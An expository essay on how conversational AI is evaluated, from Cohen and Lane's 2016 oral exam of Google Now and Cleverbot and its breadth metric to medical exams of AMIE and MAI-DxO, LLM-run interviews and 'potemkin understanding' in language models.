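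Another version replied with verses from the Qur'an. If a user typed "How shall I pray?", it picked out "pray" as the most significant word and returned the verses that contained it. Five Muslim and six non-Muslim students judged whether its answers were relevant to the input. The Muslims found 58 percent of the answers unrelated, and the non-Muslims about half. Abu Shawar and Atwell suggest that the non-Muslims lacked the background to judge, so replacing expert judges with ordinary users is not always an improvement. The third version answered common questions about a university department, and Abu Shawar and Atwell compared it with a search engine, which students would otherwise have used.

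The comparison with a search engine is particularly useful because a department can use it to judge whether the chatbot is worth having. It is less useful for comparing that chatbot with one built for another purpose. Cohen and Lane considered the work an advance on the Loebner contests, but wanted more precise definitions, evidence that the results were reliable, and separate scores for different capabilities.

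### A machine that asks the questions

Nicola Damassino's Questioning Turing Test (2020) combines a task with imitation by reversing the roles. The machine conducts an enquiry by questioning the judge, who then decides whether the questioner was a person. The test gives the machine separate scores for reaching the correct conclusion, using few questions and seeming human.

Evasion doesn't help when the machine asks the questions, because a question that gathers no information wastes a turn. Suppose the machine must identify which of 1,024 animals the judge is thinking of by asking yes-or-no questions. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, ten are enough. A machine that names one animal after another will need about 500 on average. The number of questions therefore measures how well the machine plans its questions, which a win rate cannot measure.

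The score for seeming human can still conflict with the other two. People rarely divide the possibilities exactly in half, so a machine that does this every time may be recognised as a machine. Keeping the scores separate makes this conflict visible, and an experimenter who doesn't care about imitation can ignore the score for seeming human. But the test examines only how well a machine conducts an enquiry, so it would not show whether the machine could explain a poem or correct somebody's misunderstanding of what it had said.

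### Follow-up questions and separate abilities

If a program answers that the trophy is too big, a teacher would want to ask whether the same trophy might fit in a larger suitcase. In a fixed test, the next sentence follows regardless of the answer. Kocijan and colleagues came to think that testing common sense might require free-form answers or interactive probing, though both are harder to mark. Cohen and Lane add that a fixed answer key can miss a correct answer that its writers didn't expect, and gives a system no chance to clarify what it meant.

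An evaluator using PARADISE can score parts of a conversation with a timetable system separately and see that the system often gets the city of departure wrong, but the score doesn't show why. If a caller ends up with a train from Trento instead of Torino, the program may have misheard the name, or it may have heard the name correctly but failed to understand that "no" meant the caller wanted a different city. These two faults need quite different fixes. Cohen and Lane designed their oral exam to test such abilities one at a time, with an examiner who can ask again.

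## The oral exam for dialogue systems proposed in 2016

Cohen and Lane, of Carnegie Mellon University, published their exam in February 2016. They begin with a conversation from the previous summer with Google Now, Google's voice assistant for phones at the time. It gave the distance to the moon correctly. When the user asked how far it is from the moon to Saturn, it answered about 1.4 billion km, which is roughly Saturn's average distance from the sun. The user asked how it was computing this, and it showed search results for celestial navigation. Finally the user asked "Is the moon a thing?" and got a page of links that began with "10 Things You Didn't Know About the Moon".

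A person who can give the distance to the moon also knows that the moon is a thing. Google Now could give the distance but lacked such elementary capabilities, so it could not respond sensibly when its user began to doubt an answer. In Cohen and Lane's terms, it lacked both breadth, the ability to do many kinds of reasoning adequately, and flexibility, the ability to perform adequately on several tasks that need nearly the same knowledge. For example, it could describe the traffic to San Francisco, but when asked about the traffic via a particular motorway, it returned search results with the review site Yelp at the top.

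Researchers' usual ratings of dialogue systems didn't reveal such gaps. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) collects the definitions that various papers used. In one paper, "coherence" meant relevance to the input, and in another it meant that the whole dialogue was fluent and contained no illogical replies. Under either definition, a low coherence rating doesn't show a developer that the system can't tell whether the moon is a thing.

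### Thirteen capabilities and nine concepts

The exam starts from a list of capabilities, which are general kinds of behaviour such as defining something. Cohen and Lane chose 13 and sorted them into four categories, assuming that those in the same category need very similar knowledge and reasoning. The table gives their technical labels in plain words.

| Category | Capability | Example question | Correct answer |
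|---|---|---|---|
| What objects are | Classify an object | Is a car a type of vehicle? | Yes |
| | Define it | Define car. | A four-wheeled vehicle, usually with a petrol engine |
| | Say what it has | Do cars have ears? | No |
| Searching for objects | Search a class | What cars do you know of? | Over 10,000 |
| | Search by property | What blue used cars do you know of? | 14 of them |
| | Narrow the search | Are any of them convertible? | None |
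| | Change the search | How about red? | 12 of them |
| What actions involve | Effects | Does a person who rides a bus stay in the same place? | No |
| | Preconditions | Does a person need money to ride a bus? | Yes |
| | Course of events | What happens while riding a bus? | The driver follows the route and stops at the scheduled stops |
| Simple planning | Propose a plan | I want to go downtown. | Take the 4b bus |
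| | Effects of a particular step | Will the 4b take me downtown? | Yes |
| | Preconditions of a particular step | Can I board the 4b at this corner? | No |

An examiner applies each capability to an everyday concept. The exam uses nine concepts, of which five are objects (moon, sports team, coffee shop, city and car) and four are actions (playing a game, drinking, driving and paying). Seven of the capabilities apply to objects and six to actions, for 59 possible combinations. Several of the concepts relate to things Google Now could already do. For example, it could give directions to a nearby coffee shop, so it seemed fair to ask what it knew about coffee shops, cars and driving.

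### An elicitation trial

Cohen and Lane call one exam item an elicitation trial. A software tool shows the examiner a capability and a randomly chosen concept, along with an explanation and some sample questions. The examiner then asks their own question, or skips the trial if they can't easily think of one. After the system replies, the examiner may rephrase the question or ask for clarification. The system may also ask for clarification.

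The examiner marks the trial "pass", "fail" or "alternative". "Alternative" means that the system gave the user the right information without showing the capability, and it counts as a fail in the scoring. This may have lowered Google Now's score, because it tended to show web pages when it had no direct answer. A page that contained the answer would have satisfied many users. Cohen and Lane don't report how often examiners used "alternative".

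In one trial the tool chose the concept "moon" and the capability of saying what an object has. The examiner asked, "Do moons have gravity?" and the program replied "Duh." People say this when something is obviously true, so the answer might have been correct, and a judge in an imitation test could well have found it convincingly human. The examiner wasn't sure and typed "Yes or no." The program answered "Or none of the above?" and failed the trial.

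Anyone who meant "yes" by "Duh" could have confirmed it in one word, so the follow-up question showed that the program had probably not meant anything by it. The examiner's second suggestion in Turing's viva voce similarly tests more than a rule for counting syllables. With a fixed list of questions, the marker would have had to guess what "Duh" meant.

Some capabilities, such as narrowing a search, exist only in a dialogue. To test this one, an examiner asked a program what moons Saturn has, and it named Titan, Enceladus "and others". The examiner then asked whether any of them had volcanic activity. The program failed, returning search results about volcanoes that started with the volcanology of Mars. It had evidently searched for volcanic activity without connecting it to the moons. The second question could only be asked after the program had replied to the first, because "them" refers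 to the moons in that reply.

### From marks to scores

The scores follow from the marks in three steps:

1. A capability's score is the share of its trials that the system passed.
2. A category's score is the average of its capability scores.
3. The total is the sum of the four category scores, so it runs from 0 to 4.

Breadth measures how evenly the total is spread over the categories:

Breadth = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ) ÷ ln n

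Here n is the number of categories and each q is one category's share of the total. The part in brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is divided. Dividing by ln n makes 1 the highest possible value. With four categories, a system that can do only one has a breadth of 0. Breadth is 0.5 for a system that does equally well in two and fails the others, 0.79 for one that does equally well in three, and 1 for one that does equally well in all four. A system that passes nothing gets 0 by definition.

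Flexibility uses the same formula within a single category, with the shares of that category's three or four capabilities. A system that can define a car but knows nothing else about cars therefore has a flexibility of 0 for objects.

### The exam of 2015

Cohen and Lane had six examiners test three candidates: Google Now, a chatbot called Cleverbot and a graduate student from their own laboratory. Each examiner tested every candidate twice on each of 13 capabilities, for a total of 468 trials. The examiners spoke to Google Now, typed to Cleverbot and questioned the student anonymously over internet chat. The student couldn't search the web. The order of the candidates varied between examiners so that practice or fatigue would not favour any of them. A trial took 62 seconds on average, and an examiner could test one candidate in about 27 minutes.

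| Category | Cleverbot: score | Flexibility | Google Now: score | Flexibility | Student: score | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What objects are | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Searching for objects | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| What actions involve | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Simple planning | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
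| **Total score and breadth** | 0.31 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 3.63 | 1.00 |

Each candidate had 12 trials per capability, so the number of passes can be calculated from the scores. Cleverbot passed 12 of its 156 trials, Google Now 40 and the student 140.

The most informative result is that Google Now defined objects as well as the student did but did poorly on other questions about them. The student failed only one of the 36 object trials, so Google Now must have passed at least 11 of its 12 definition trials. That leaves at most three passes in the 24 trials that asked whether an object had some part or belonged to some class, such as whether a car is a vehicle.

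A program that answered "yes" or "no" at random would pass about 12 of those 24 trials. Google Now's failures therefore suggest that it mostly didn't treat the question as one that needed a yes or a no, rather than that it had false beliefs about cars. A developer would know from this to start with how it recognizes yes-or-no questions.

The coin-tosser also shows that the exam can reward guessing. Six of the 13 capabilities use yes-no questions, two in each category except searching. If examiners accepted lucky guesses, the coin-tosser would score 0.33 in three categories and about 1.0 in total, nearly the same as Google Now, though it would be useless. PARADISE, the older method for scoring telephone systems, subtracts what a system would get right by chance, but Cohen and Lane's formulas have no such correction. An examiner could ask "Why?" after every "yes", but the procedure leaves follow-up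 questions to the examiner's discretion.

### What an imitation test made of Cleverbot

Cleverbot had done extremely well in an imitation test four years earlier. Rollo Carpenter, who also wrote the Loebner winner Jabberwacky, built it to reuse what people type. According to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, it had stored about 65 million conversations with internet users. When someone asks it a question, it looks for replies that people once gave to the same question and picks one that suits the conversation so far, which is why its replies sound human.

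The test took place in September 2011 at a festival in Guwahati, India. According to Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011), 30 volunteers each typed for four minutes with an unknown partner, which was Cleverbot for half of them and a person for the rest. Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test* reports that people rated how human the conversations seemed on a scale from 0 to 10, and that Cleverbot set a record with 59.3 percent from 1,334 votes. The human partners scored 63.3 percent, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Software tricks people into thinking it is human* (2011).

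Cleverbot's rating was 94 percent of the rating for people, but its total in the oral exam was 9 percent of the student's. The exam results support Carpenter's own statement that passing a Turing test shows an ability to imitate intelligence but doesn't prove that intelligence is there.

The comparison is rough. The Guwahati figure is an average rating, not the share of people Cleverbot fooled, although Live Science reported it that way. Huma Shah, who was organising Turing tests for the following year, asked whether the participants had ever used a chatbot. Carpenter also used a stronger version in competitions. It searched its database 42 times for each reply, compared with three times for the public version. The exam tested a publicly accessible system, so the version used in Guwahati might have passed a few more trials. But more searches would only find a better-fitting old reply, and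 it's hard to see how that would let Cleverbot narrow a search or plan a trip.

### Calculating Google Now's breadth

Google Now's category scores were 0.39, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.33. Dividing each by their sum, 1.04, gives shares of 0.375, 0.202, 0.106 and 0.317. The breadth is then

(0.368 + 0.323 + 0.238 + 0.364) ÷ 1.386 ≈ 0.93,

where each number in brackets is −q ln q for one category, and 1.386 is ln 4. Cohen and Lane report 0.91, because they didn't calculate breadth from all six examiners together. They divided the examiners into two groups of three in every possible way, calculated a breadth for each group, and used the differences between groups to estimate how much the result would vary if someone repeated the exam.

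Small groups of examiners make a system look less even than it is. Google Now passed only four trials about actions. If one group had seen all four and the other none, with the system's other passes split equally, the first group would have found a breadth of 0.98 and the second 0.77, for an average of 0.87. If each group had seen two of the four, both would have found 0.93. An average over all the ways of dividing the examiners includes some lopsided splits, so it is lower than the figure for all six examiners together.

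Because of this bias, Cohen and Lane warn that breadth should be compared only between systems with the same number of trials. This isn't quite enough, because the bias also depends on how many trials a system passes. Cleverbot's breadth is about 0.85 if calculated from all its trials, but the published figure is 0.71. It passed only one planning trial, so in every split one of the two groups contained no planning success. About half of the reported gap in breadth between the two programs (0.91 against 0.71) may come from Cleverbot's small number of passes. Calculated from all the trials, the figures are 0.93 and 0.85.

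### How far to trust the differences

Cohen and Lane claim "reasonable reliability" for the method, which seems generous for single categories. After they corrected for testing several categories at once, the two programs' differences in what objects are and in simple planning were statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. Differences in the other two categories were not significant even at 10 percent. Their estimates of breadth and flexibility varied too much to show which program was better.

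The total is more reliable than this suggests. Individual examiners' scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 for Cleverbot and 0.25 for Google Now. With six examiners, the difference of 0.73 between the totals is about six times its standard error, which would hardly ever happen by chance. So six people, each spending just under an hour testing both programs, were enough to show that Google Now was more capable. On actions, the programs scored 0.06 and 0.11, and Cohen and Lane would have needed more than 50 examiners to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a difference that small.

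Some of the variation arises because the examiners worded their own questions on concepts that the tool had picked at random, so Google Now and Cleverbot didn't face the same exam. Each examiner also marked only their own trials, and nobody checked whether a second person would have given the same marks, so we can't tell a strict examiner from one who asked hard questions. The marking wasn't blind either, since the examiners spoke to one program and typed to the other. Saving the transcripts and having other people mark them without knowing which program had answered would solve most of these problems with little effort, though the questions would still differ.

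The basic decision to have people mark specific behaviour looks sound. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), who call human judgments of dialogue systems notoriously variable, compared several ways of collecting them and found that having people label particular behaviours in a conversation worked better than having them give ratings on a scale. An examiner who decides whether a program has answered a question about cars is labelling a particular behaviour.

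### Full marks for being equally bad

Breadth depends only on the proportions between the categories, not on how good a system is, which is a more serious problem than noise. A program that passed 3 percent of the trials in every category would have a breadth of 1, the same as the student. A program that passed every trial in three categories and a quarter of the trials in the fourth would have a breadth of 0.93.

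Progress can even lower the breadth score. If Google Now's planning had been perfect and nothing else had changed, its total would have risen from 1.04 to about 1.7, but its breadth would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.78. The flexibility score has the same defect. Google Now passed more than twice as many of the trials on objects as Cleverbot but scored lower for flexibility, 0.48 against 0.54, because most of its passes were for definitions.

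Cohen and Lane report the total alongside breadth, so a reader of both won't be misled. They wanted these measures partly to detect impostors. Programmers had already automated IQ tests without building anything generally intelligent, and a program of that kind would do well in one category and badly in the others. Readers can detect such a program from its breadth, provided they first check that the total is respectable.

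Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, discuss the same problem. If we measure a system's regularity by how little its results vary, a system that is always wrong is perfectly regular. They think it matters most where a system fails. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be very general, but an ordinary pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it can't handle very large numbers. They therefore group problems by difficulty and measure how much a system's results vary within each level. A system that solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it counts as perfectly general.

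This measure describes the trouble with Google Now better than entropy does. Google Now gave the distance to the moon but failed on whether the moon is a thing, so it missed easy questions while answering harder ones. But the measure requires an estimate of each problem's difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo base their estimates on the results of many systems, including about 40 that had played Atari games, and three candidates would be far too few. The measure also doesn't replace a measure of ability, because a system that is perfect up to a low level of difficulty counts as just as general as one that is perfect up to a high level.

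Another solution is to combine level and evenness in one number. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) does this with different kinds of average. The arithmetic mean lets a strong category make up for a weak one. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, allows less of this. The harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, allows less still. The table applies all three to the category scores from the oral exam.

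| | Cleverbot | Google Now | Student | A program that passes 3% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth, from all trials | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Geometric mean | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The uniformly weak program now comes last, and the student loses almost nothing because their scores were both high and even. Fourati averages over the whole range between the harmonic and the arithmetic mean. Applied to ten cognitive abilities, this method reduces the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 58 to 24 percent, mainly because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories.

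These averages are very sensitive to zeros, which is awkward for a small exam. If Cleverbot had failed the one planning question it passed, its geometric and harmonic means would both have dropped to zero. Fourati replaces a zero with a tiny positive number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 percent would be about 32 percent if that number were a thousand times larger.

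*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes two simpler approaches. One grades a system by its lowest level across tasks, which would give Google Now 0.11. The other counts how many kinds of task the system has mastered. By any reasonable standard, Google Now has mastered none and the student has mastered all four or close to it. Both approaches lose a lot of detail, but neither gives a system a higher score for being equally bad at everything.

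### One student and one list of capabilities

The exam's human standard was a single student, who Cohen and Lane say isn't meant to represent the average human. The student's score of 3.63 therefore shows little more than that a person can do most of the tasks, and it isn't a pass mark. The student failed 10 of the 48 search trials, perhaps because a question such as what blue used cars someone knows of is easier to answer with a database. A system could beat people in that category without being better at conversation.

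Cohen and Lane acknowledge that they also chose the capabilities according to their own interests. Google Now scored higher than Cleverbot in all four categories, so weighting them differently would not put Cleverbot ahead, though using different categories might. The list contains no small talk, jokes or sympathy, which are closer to what people wanted from Cleverbot. Cohen and Lane mention an earlier study that traced a chatbot's naturalness to four factors, including manners and originality, and suggest that these could become further categories.

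They hoped that researchers would agree on a shared list. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test for spoken dialogue systems, shows one way to draw up such a list with less influence from its designers. It takes nine broad capabilities from research on communication. Its designers then chose the more specific capabilities under each by combining a literature review with many votes, in which people compared two capabilities at a time. But voters probably favour capabilities they have noticed themselves using. Few are likely to vote for knowing that cars don't have ears, although questions of that sort exposed Google Now's limitations.

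### Later use

Researchers cited the exam but apparently never ran it again. Radziwill and Benton (2017), in *Evaluating Quality of Chatbots and Intelligent Conversational Agents*, reviewed the literature and compiled a long list of qualities that a good chatbot should have. They credit Cohen and Lane with two of them, graceful degradation (failing in a way the user can cope with) and breadth of knowledge with flexibility in interpreting it. These were measurements in the exam, and listing them as general virtues changes their meaning slightly, because the exam tested what a system could do with its knowledge, not how much it had. Radziwill and Benton also review seven earlier methods for assessing quality, including PARADISE but not the oral exam.

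The time required may be part of the reason. The 468 trials took about eight hours of examiners' time, which is modest for a published study but a lot for a developer who wants to test a new version every week. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, describe the same obstacle to examining students. They value oral exams because an examiner can ask for the reasoning behind an answer and resolve an ambiguous one with a follow-up question, but such exams "scale poorly" as long as every candidate needs a human examiner.

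## Oral examination of language models today

Medical schools examine candidates one at a time because a written exam can't show how a doctor questions a patient. Many use the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual form, in which candidates move through a series of timed stations. At each station, a trained actor plays a patient with a particular complaint, and the candidate has a set task, such as taking a medical history, interpreting test results or advising the patient.

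An OSCE divides the work that Cohen and Lane gave to a single examiner. Somebody writes the case, an actor answers the candidate's questions, and others mark the performance. The candidate asks most of the questions, so the exam also tests whether the candidate can find out what it needs to know.

### AMIE and the patient-actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of this kind given to AMIE, a Google language model trained for medical conversation, partly on simulated consultations in which it played the doctor, the patient and a critic. The study compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors, who had a median of seven years' experience after their training. Twenty actors, who were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, played the patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the United Kingdom.

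Each scenario went through four steps:

1. The actor had two typed consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order and without knowing which was which.
2. After each consultation, the doctor or AMIE listed three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and proposed tests, treatment and follow-up.
3. The actor rated the consultation.
4. Three specialists in the relevant field rated both consultations, along with the diagnoses and plans, also without knowing whose they were.

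Most of the rating scales came from forms that British medical bodies use for real doctors, with items such as politeness, listening and how well the doctor dealt with the patient's concerns. The specialists also had a marking guide for each scenario. The guide for one sample case, a patient coughing up blood, lists the tests a good candidate should order, including a chest X-ray and a bronchoscopy.

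Tu and colleagues told both AMIE and the doctors not to reveal whether they were human, which kept the marking blind. None of the marks was for seeming human. An oral exam can therefore use the blind comparison of an imitation test without making deception a goal.

The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 items, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in how well AMIE and the doctors avoided making things up, or in whether they rightly advised patients to be seen in person. AMIE's lists of diagnoses were also more accurate. They always had ten entries, while the doctors' averaged about five, which gave AMIE more chances to include the right one. But AMIE was also more accurate when only the first diagnosis counted.

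Thirty wins out of 32 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people marked every item after reading the same conversation, and a good general impression can raise all the marks together. AMIE's replies were longer and better organised than the doctors', which Tu and colleagues suggest may have made it seem to take more time over the patient.

To find out where AMIE's advantage in diagnosis came from, the researchers also gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for diagnoses. It did about as well as it had with its own consultations, and better than the doctors who had asked the questions. AMIE was evidently about as good as the doctors at questioning patients and better at interpreting the answers. A total score would not have shown this difference, which a developer could use to decide what to improve.

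The exam was unfair to the doctors, since they seldom consult by live chat and had only two practice sessions. It was also unlike ordinary practice, where much of the work is ruling out disease. Only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new and worrying diagnosis, so a candidate that suspected disease too readily would have lost few marks. In a separate simulation, AMIE was less accurate at diagnosing patients whose English was poor.

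### Pictures, repeat visits and video

Later studies added stations closer to real practice. In one, the actors uploaded skin photographs, laboratory results and heart tracings during the chat. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), each patient came back for three visits with new symptoms or test results, and both AMIE and the doctors could consult clinical guidelines. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, another version of the paper, reports 100 such scenarios and 21 doctors.

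*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) addresses the objection about live chat by letting the doctors see and hear the patient. The table gives some of the actors' ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Item | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Doctors, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being polite | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Making the patient feel at ease | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
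| Listening | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Assessing the condition | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

AMIE and the doctors scored about the same on the first three items. AMIE had beaten the doctors on all three in the typed exam, so its advantage in manner there may well have come from the text format. It kept an advantage in assessing the condition, but the difference was barely significant. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because AMIE had changed in the meantime and it is harder to hide which party is the machine on a video call than in a chat.

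### A candidate that must order its own tests

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported results from an exam in which the candidate has to decide what information to seek. Existing medical AI systems typically receive the symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A model can do well when given all this information and still be unable to choose which test to order.

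*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam based on 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The candidate first gets a short summary of a case. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The candidate can then ask questions, order tests or give its one final diagnosis.

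Language models run the exam. One of them, the Gatekeeper, has the complete case file and reveals a finding only if the candidate asks for it specifically. A request for "blood work" is too vague, so the candidate has to name the blood test. A second model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and gives it one to five marks. Four or more marks count as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The exam also adds up what the tests would cost at an American hospital, plus $300 for each visit. Without this second score, a candidate could order every test. The cost has much the same role as the number of questions in Damassino's reversed version of the Turing test.

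Microsoft's candidate, MAI-DxO, is a program that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of the journal's cases correctly. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

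The references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so the size of the machine's lead depends a good deal on what the physicians are allowed to use, and also on which physicians are tested. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that these physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or whole teams. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison for generalists, and the machine's lead there is 33 points instead of 47.

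The panel of imaginary doctors seems to explain only part of the success. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's model o3 scored 78.6 percent without the panel, at $7,850 per case, and 79.9 percent with it, at $2,397. For that model, the main benefit was cheaper testing. Averaged over models from several companies, the panel added 11 points. IT之家 reports that, according to the 2026 study's data, much of the improvement also came from stronger underlying models.

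Some of those models may have been trained on the answers, since the journal prints the solution to every case. Nori and colleagues therefore kept the 56 newest cases apart as a final test, but the newest of these date from 2025, and models keep being trained on later text. The result on emergency cases is less likely to be affected, because according to IT之家 those cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of hospital records, and not from published puzzles.

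In both sets of cases, the candidates questioned a program and never met a patient. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will independently assess the same patients.

### Language models as examiners

Oral exams run by people take a lot of work. In the AMIE study, actors typed for up to 106 hours across 318 consultations, and specialists did 954 separate markings. Microsoft's exam avoids most of this work because programs answer the candidate's questions and mark the diagnosis.

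Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, applied the same idea to general subjects. They had predecessors, among them KIEval, which tests a model's knowledge in a simulated dialogue so that memorised answers are less useful. Their own exam is a loop:

1. The examiner, a language model, rewords a question from an existing test.
2. The candidate answers, and the examiner marks the answer.
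3. If the answer is wrong, the examiner points out the problem without giving the solution, and the candidate tries again.
4. The examiner asks a follow-up question about the answer, such as how the candidate worked out somebody's rate of water consumption per mile, and marks the reply.
5. At the end, the examiner writes a report with scores, typical errors and examples.

OpenAI's GPT-4o examined six models, including itself. On difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o solved 44 percent at the first attempt and 64 percent by the third. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose from 25 to 55 percent, overtaking Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, which rose from 30 to 48. The later scores usefully measure whether a model can correct itself when somebody points out a mistake, but they also depend on how helpful the examiner's comments were.

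A fixed script can't follow up on answers well, even if it has a second question. Kim and colleagues compared their exam with MT-Bench, a well-known test of 80 tasks with two questions each. One task asks for four possible headlines and then tells the model to make the second one more casual. A candidate that had answered the first question with computer code for solving an equation was still told to make the second headline more casual. The second question depended on the first answer in only 27 of the 80 tasks. When GPT-4o examined another copy of itself, 54 of its 80 follow-up questions depended on the first answer.

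#### Memorised answers

Questions from public tests often end up in models' training text. To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues deliberately trained two small models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on the questions and answers of a mathematics test, in four variations. They trained other copies on different material. The table shows the average percentage of questions each group then answered correctly.

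| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, had not seen the test | 8 | 5 |
| OLMoE, had seen the test | 73 | 11 |
| Zephyr, had not seen the test | 8 | 2 |
| Zephyr, had seen the test | 47 | 11 |

(These are averages of the individual results. The averages that Kim and colleagues print for the original questions are slightly lower, at 69 and 42 percent.)

Rewording removed most of the unfair advantage, but this measures the effect of new opening questions, not of follow-ups. Rewriting a written test could have the same effect until the new version leaked too.

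Follow-up questions should be harder to prepare for than first questions. The number of possible conversations grows with every exchange, as in Shieber's calculation about lookup tables, so a model that has stored the solution to a problem is unlikely to have stored a reply to every question about that solution. The interviews provide some evidence that follow-ups reveal more than the first answer does. On one set of reasoning problems, GPT-4o answered 96 percent of the follow-ups correctly when it had solved the problem. DeepSeek-Math, a small mathematical model, answered 42 percent correctly when it had solved the problem and 41 percent when it had failed, so a correct answer from that model was no sign that it could explain how it got there. It may have memorised or guessed some solutions, or it may just be bad at conversation, and we can't tell which from these figures.

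### Defining a concept and using it

In 2015 Google Now could define an object and then fail elementary questions about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar gap in language models and calls it potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

The argument begins with why exams work on people. A teacher can't check every use of a concept, but can reasonably rely on a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and his definition of a haiku will show the mistake.

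Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a smallest possible set of questions that nobody who misunderstands a concept could answer entirely correctly. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts everything into examples and non-examples, and a keystone must rule out every incorrect interpretation that people actually hold. A language model might hold an incorrect interpretation that no person holds. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere, and an exam designed for people would not reveal the error.

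One study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first defined a concept, and this definition served as the keystone. The model then had to classify examples by whether they fitted the concept, write its own example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

The models defined concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40 percent of the editing tasks. The models misjudged slightly more than a quarter of the examples they were shown. Mancoridis and colleagues published this as a failure rate of 55 percent because they doubled the figure so that guessing would count as 100. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate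 lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it didn't.

#### Would a person do better?

The weak point is the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. That holds for judging whether two words rhyme, but many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one. Turing's imaginary candidate declined to write a sonnet, and nobody would conclude that he didn't know what a sonnet was. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. The examples are convincing, but they don't show how often people would fail the same tasks. The claim that no human would answer this way needs a comparison with human answers, which an ordinary exam doesn't require.

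Some of the tasks also had debatable answers. For the psychological concepts, experts labelled 40 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model that disagreed with the experts about somebody's bias may have misunderstood the concept or just read the post differently.

A second experiment needed no human markers. Each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and later marked its own answers, including some it had made slightly wrong on purpose. The marks were wrong in 31 percent of cases (published as 62, again doubled). In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong.

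Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also mark its own wrong answers as correct. That seems too strong. A person who knows what a third cousin is might still lose count of the generations. The method also counts it as a misunderstanding when a model told to write a wrong answer writes a right one, although the model may only have followed its instructions badly.

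In a simpler check, each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did so 2 percent of the time or less. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in the experiment where the models marked their own answers, so the two checks can't both be measuring understanding in general. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are poor evidence about current models.

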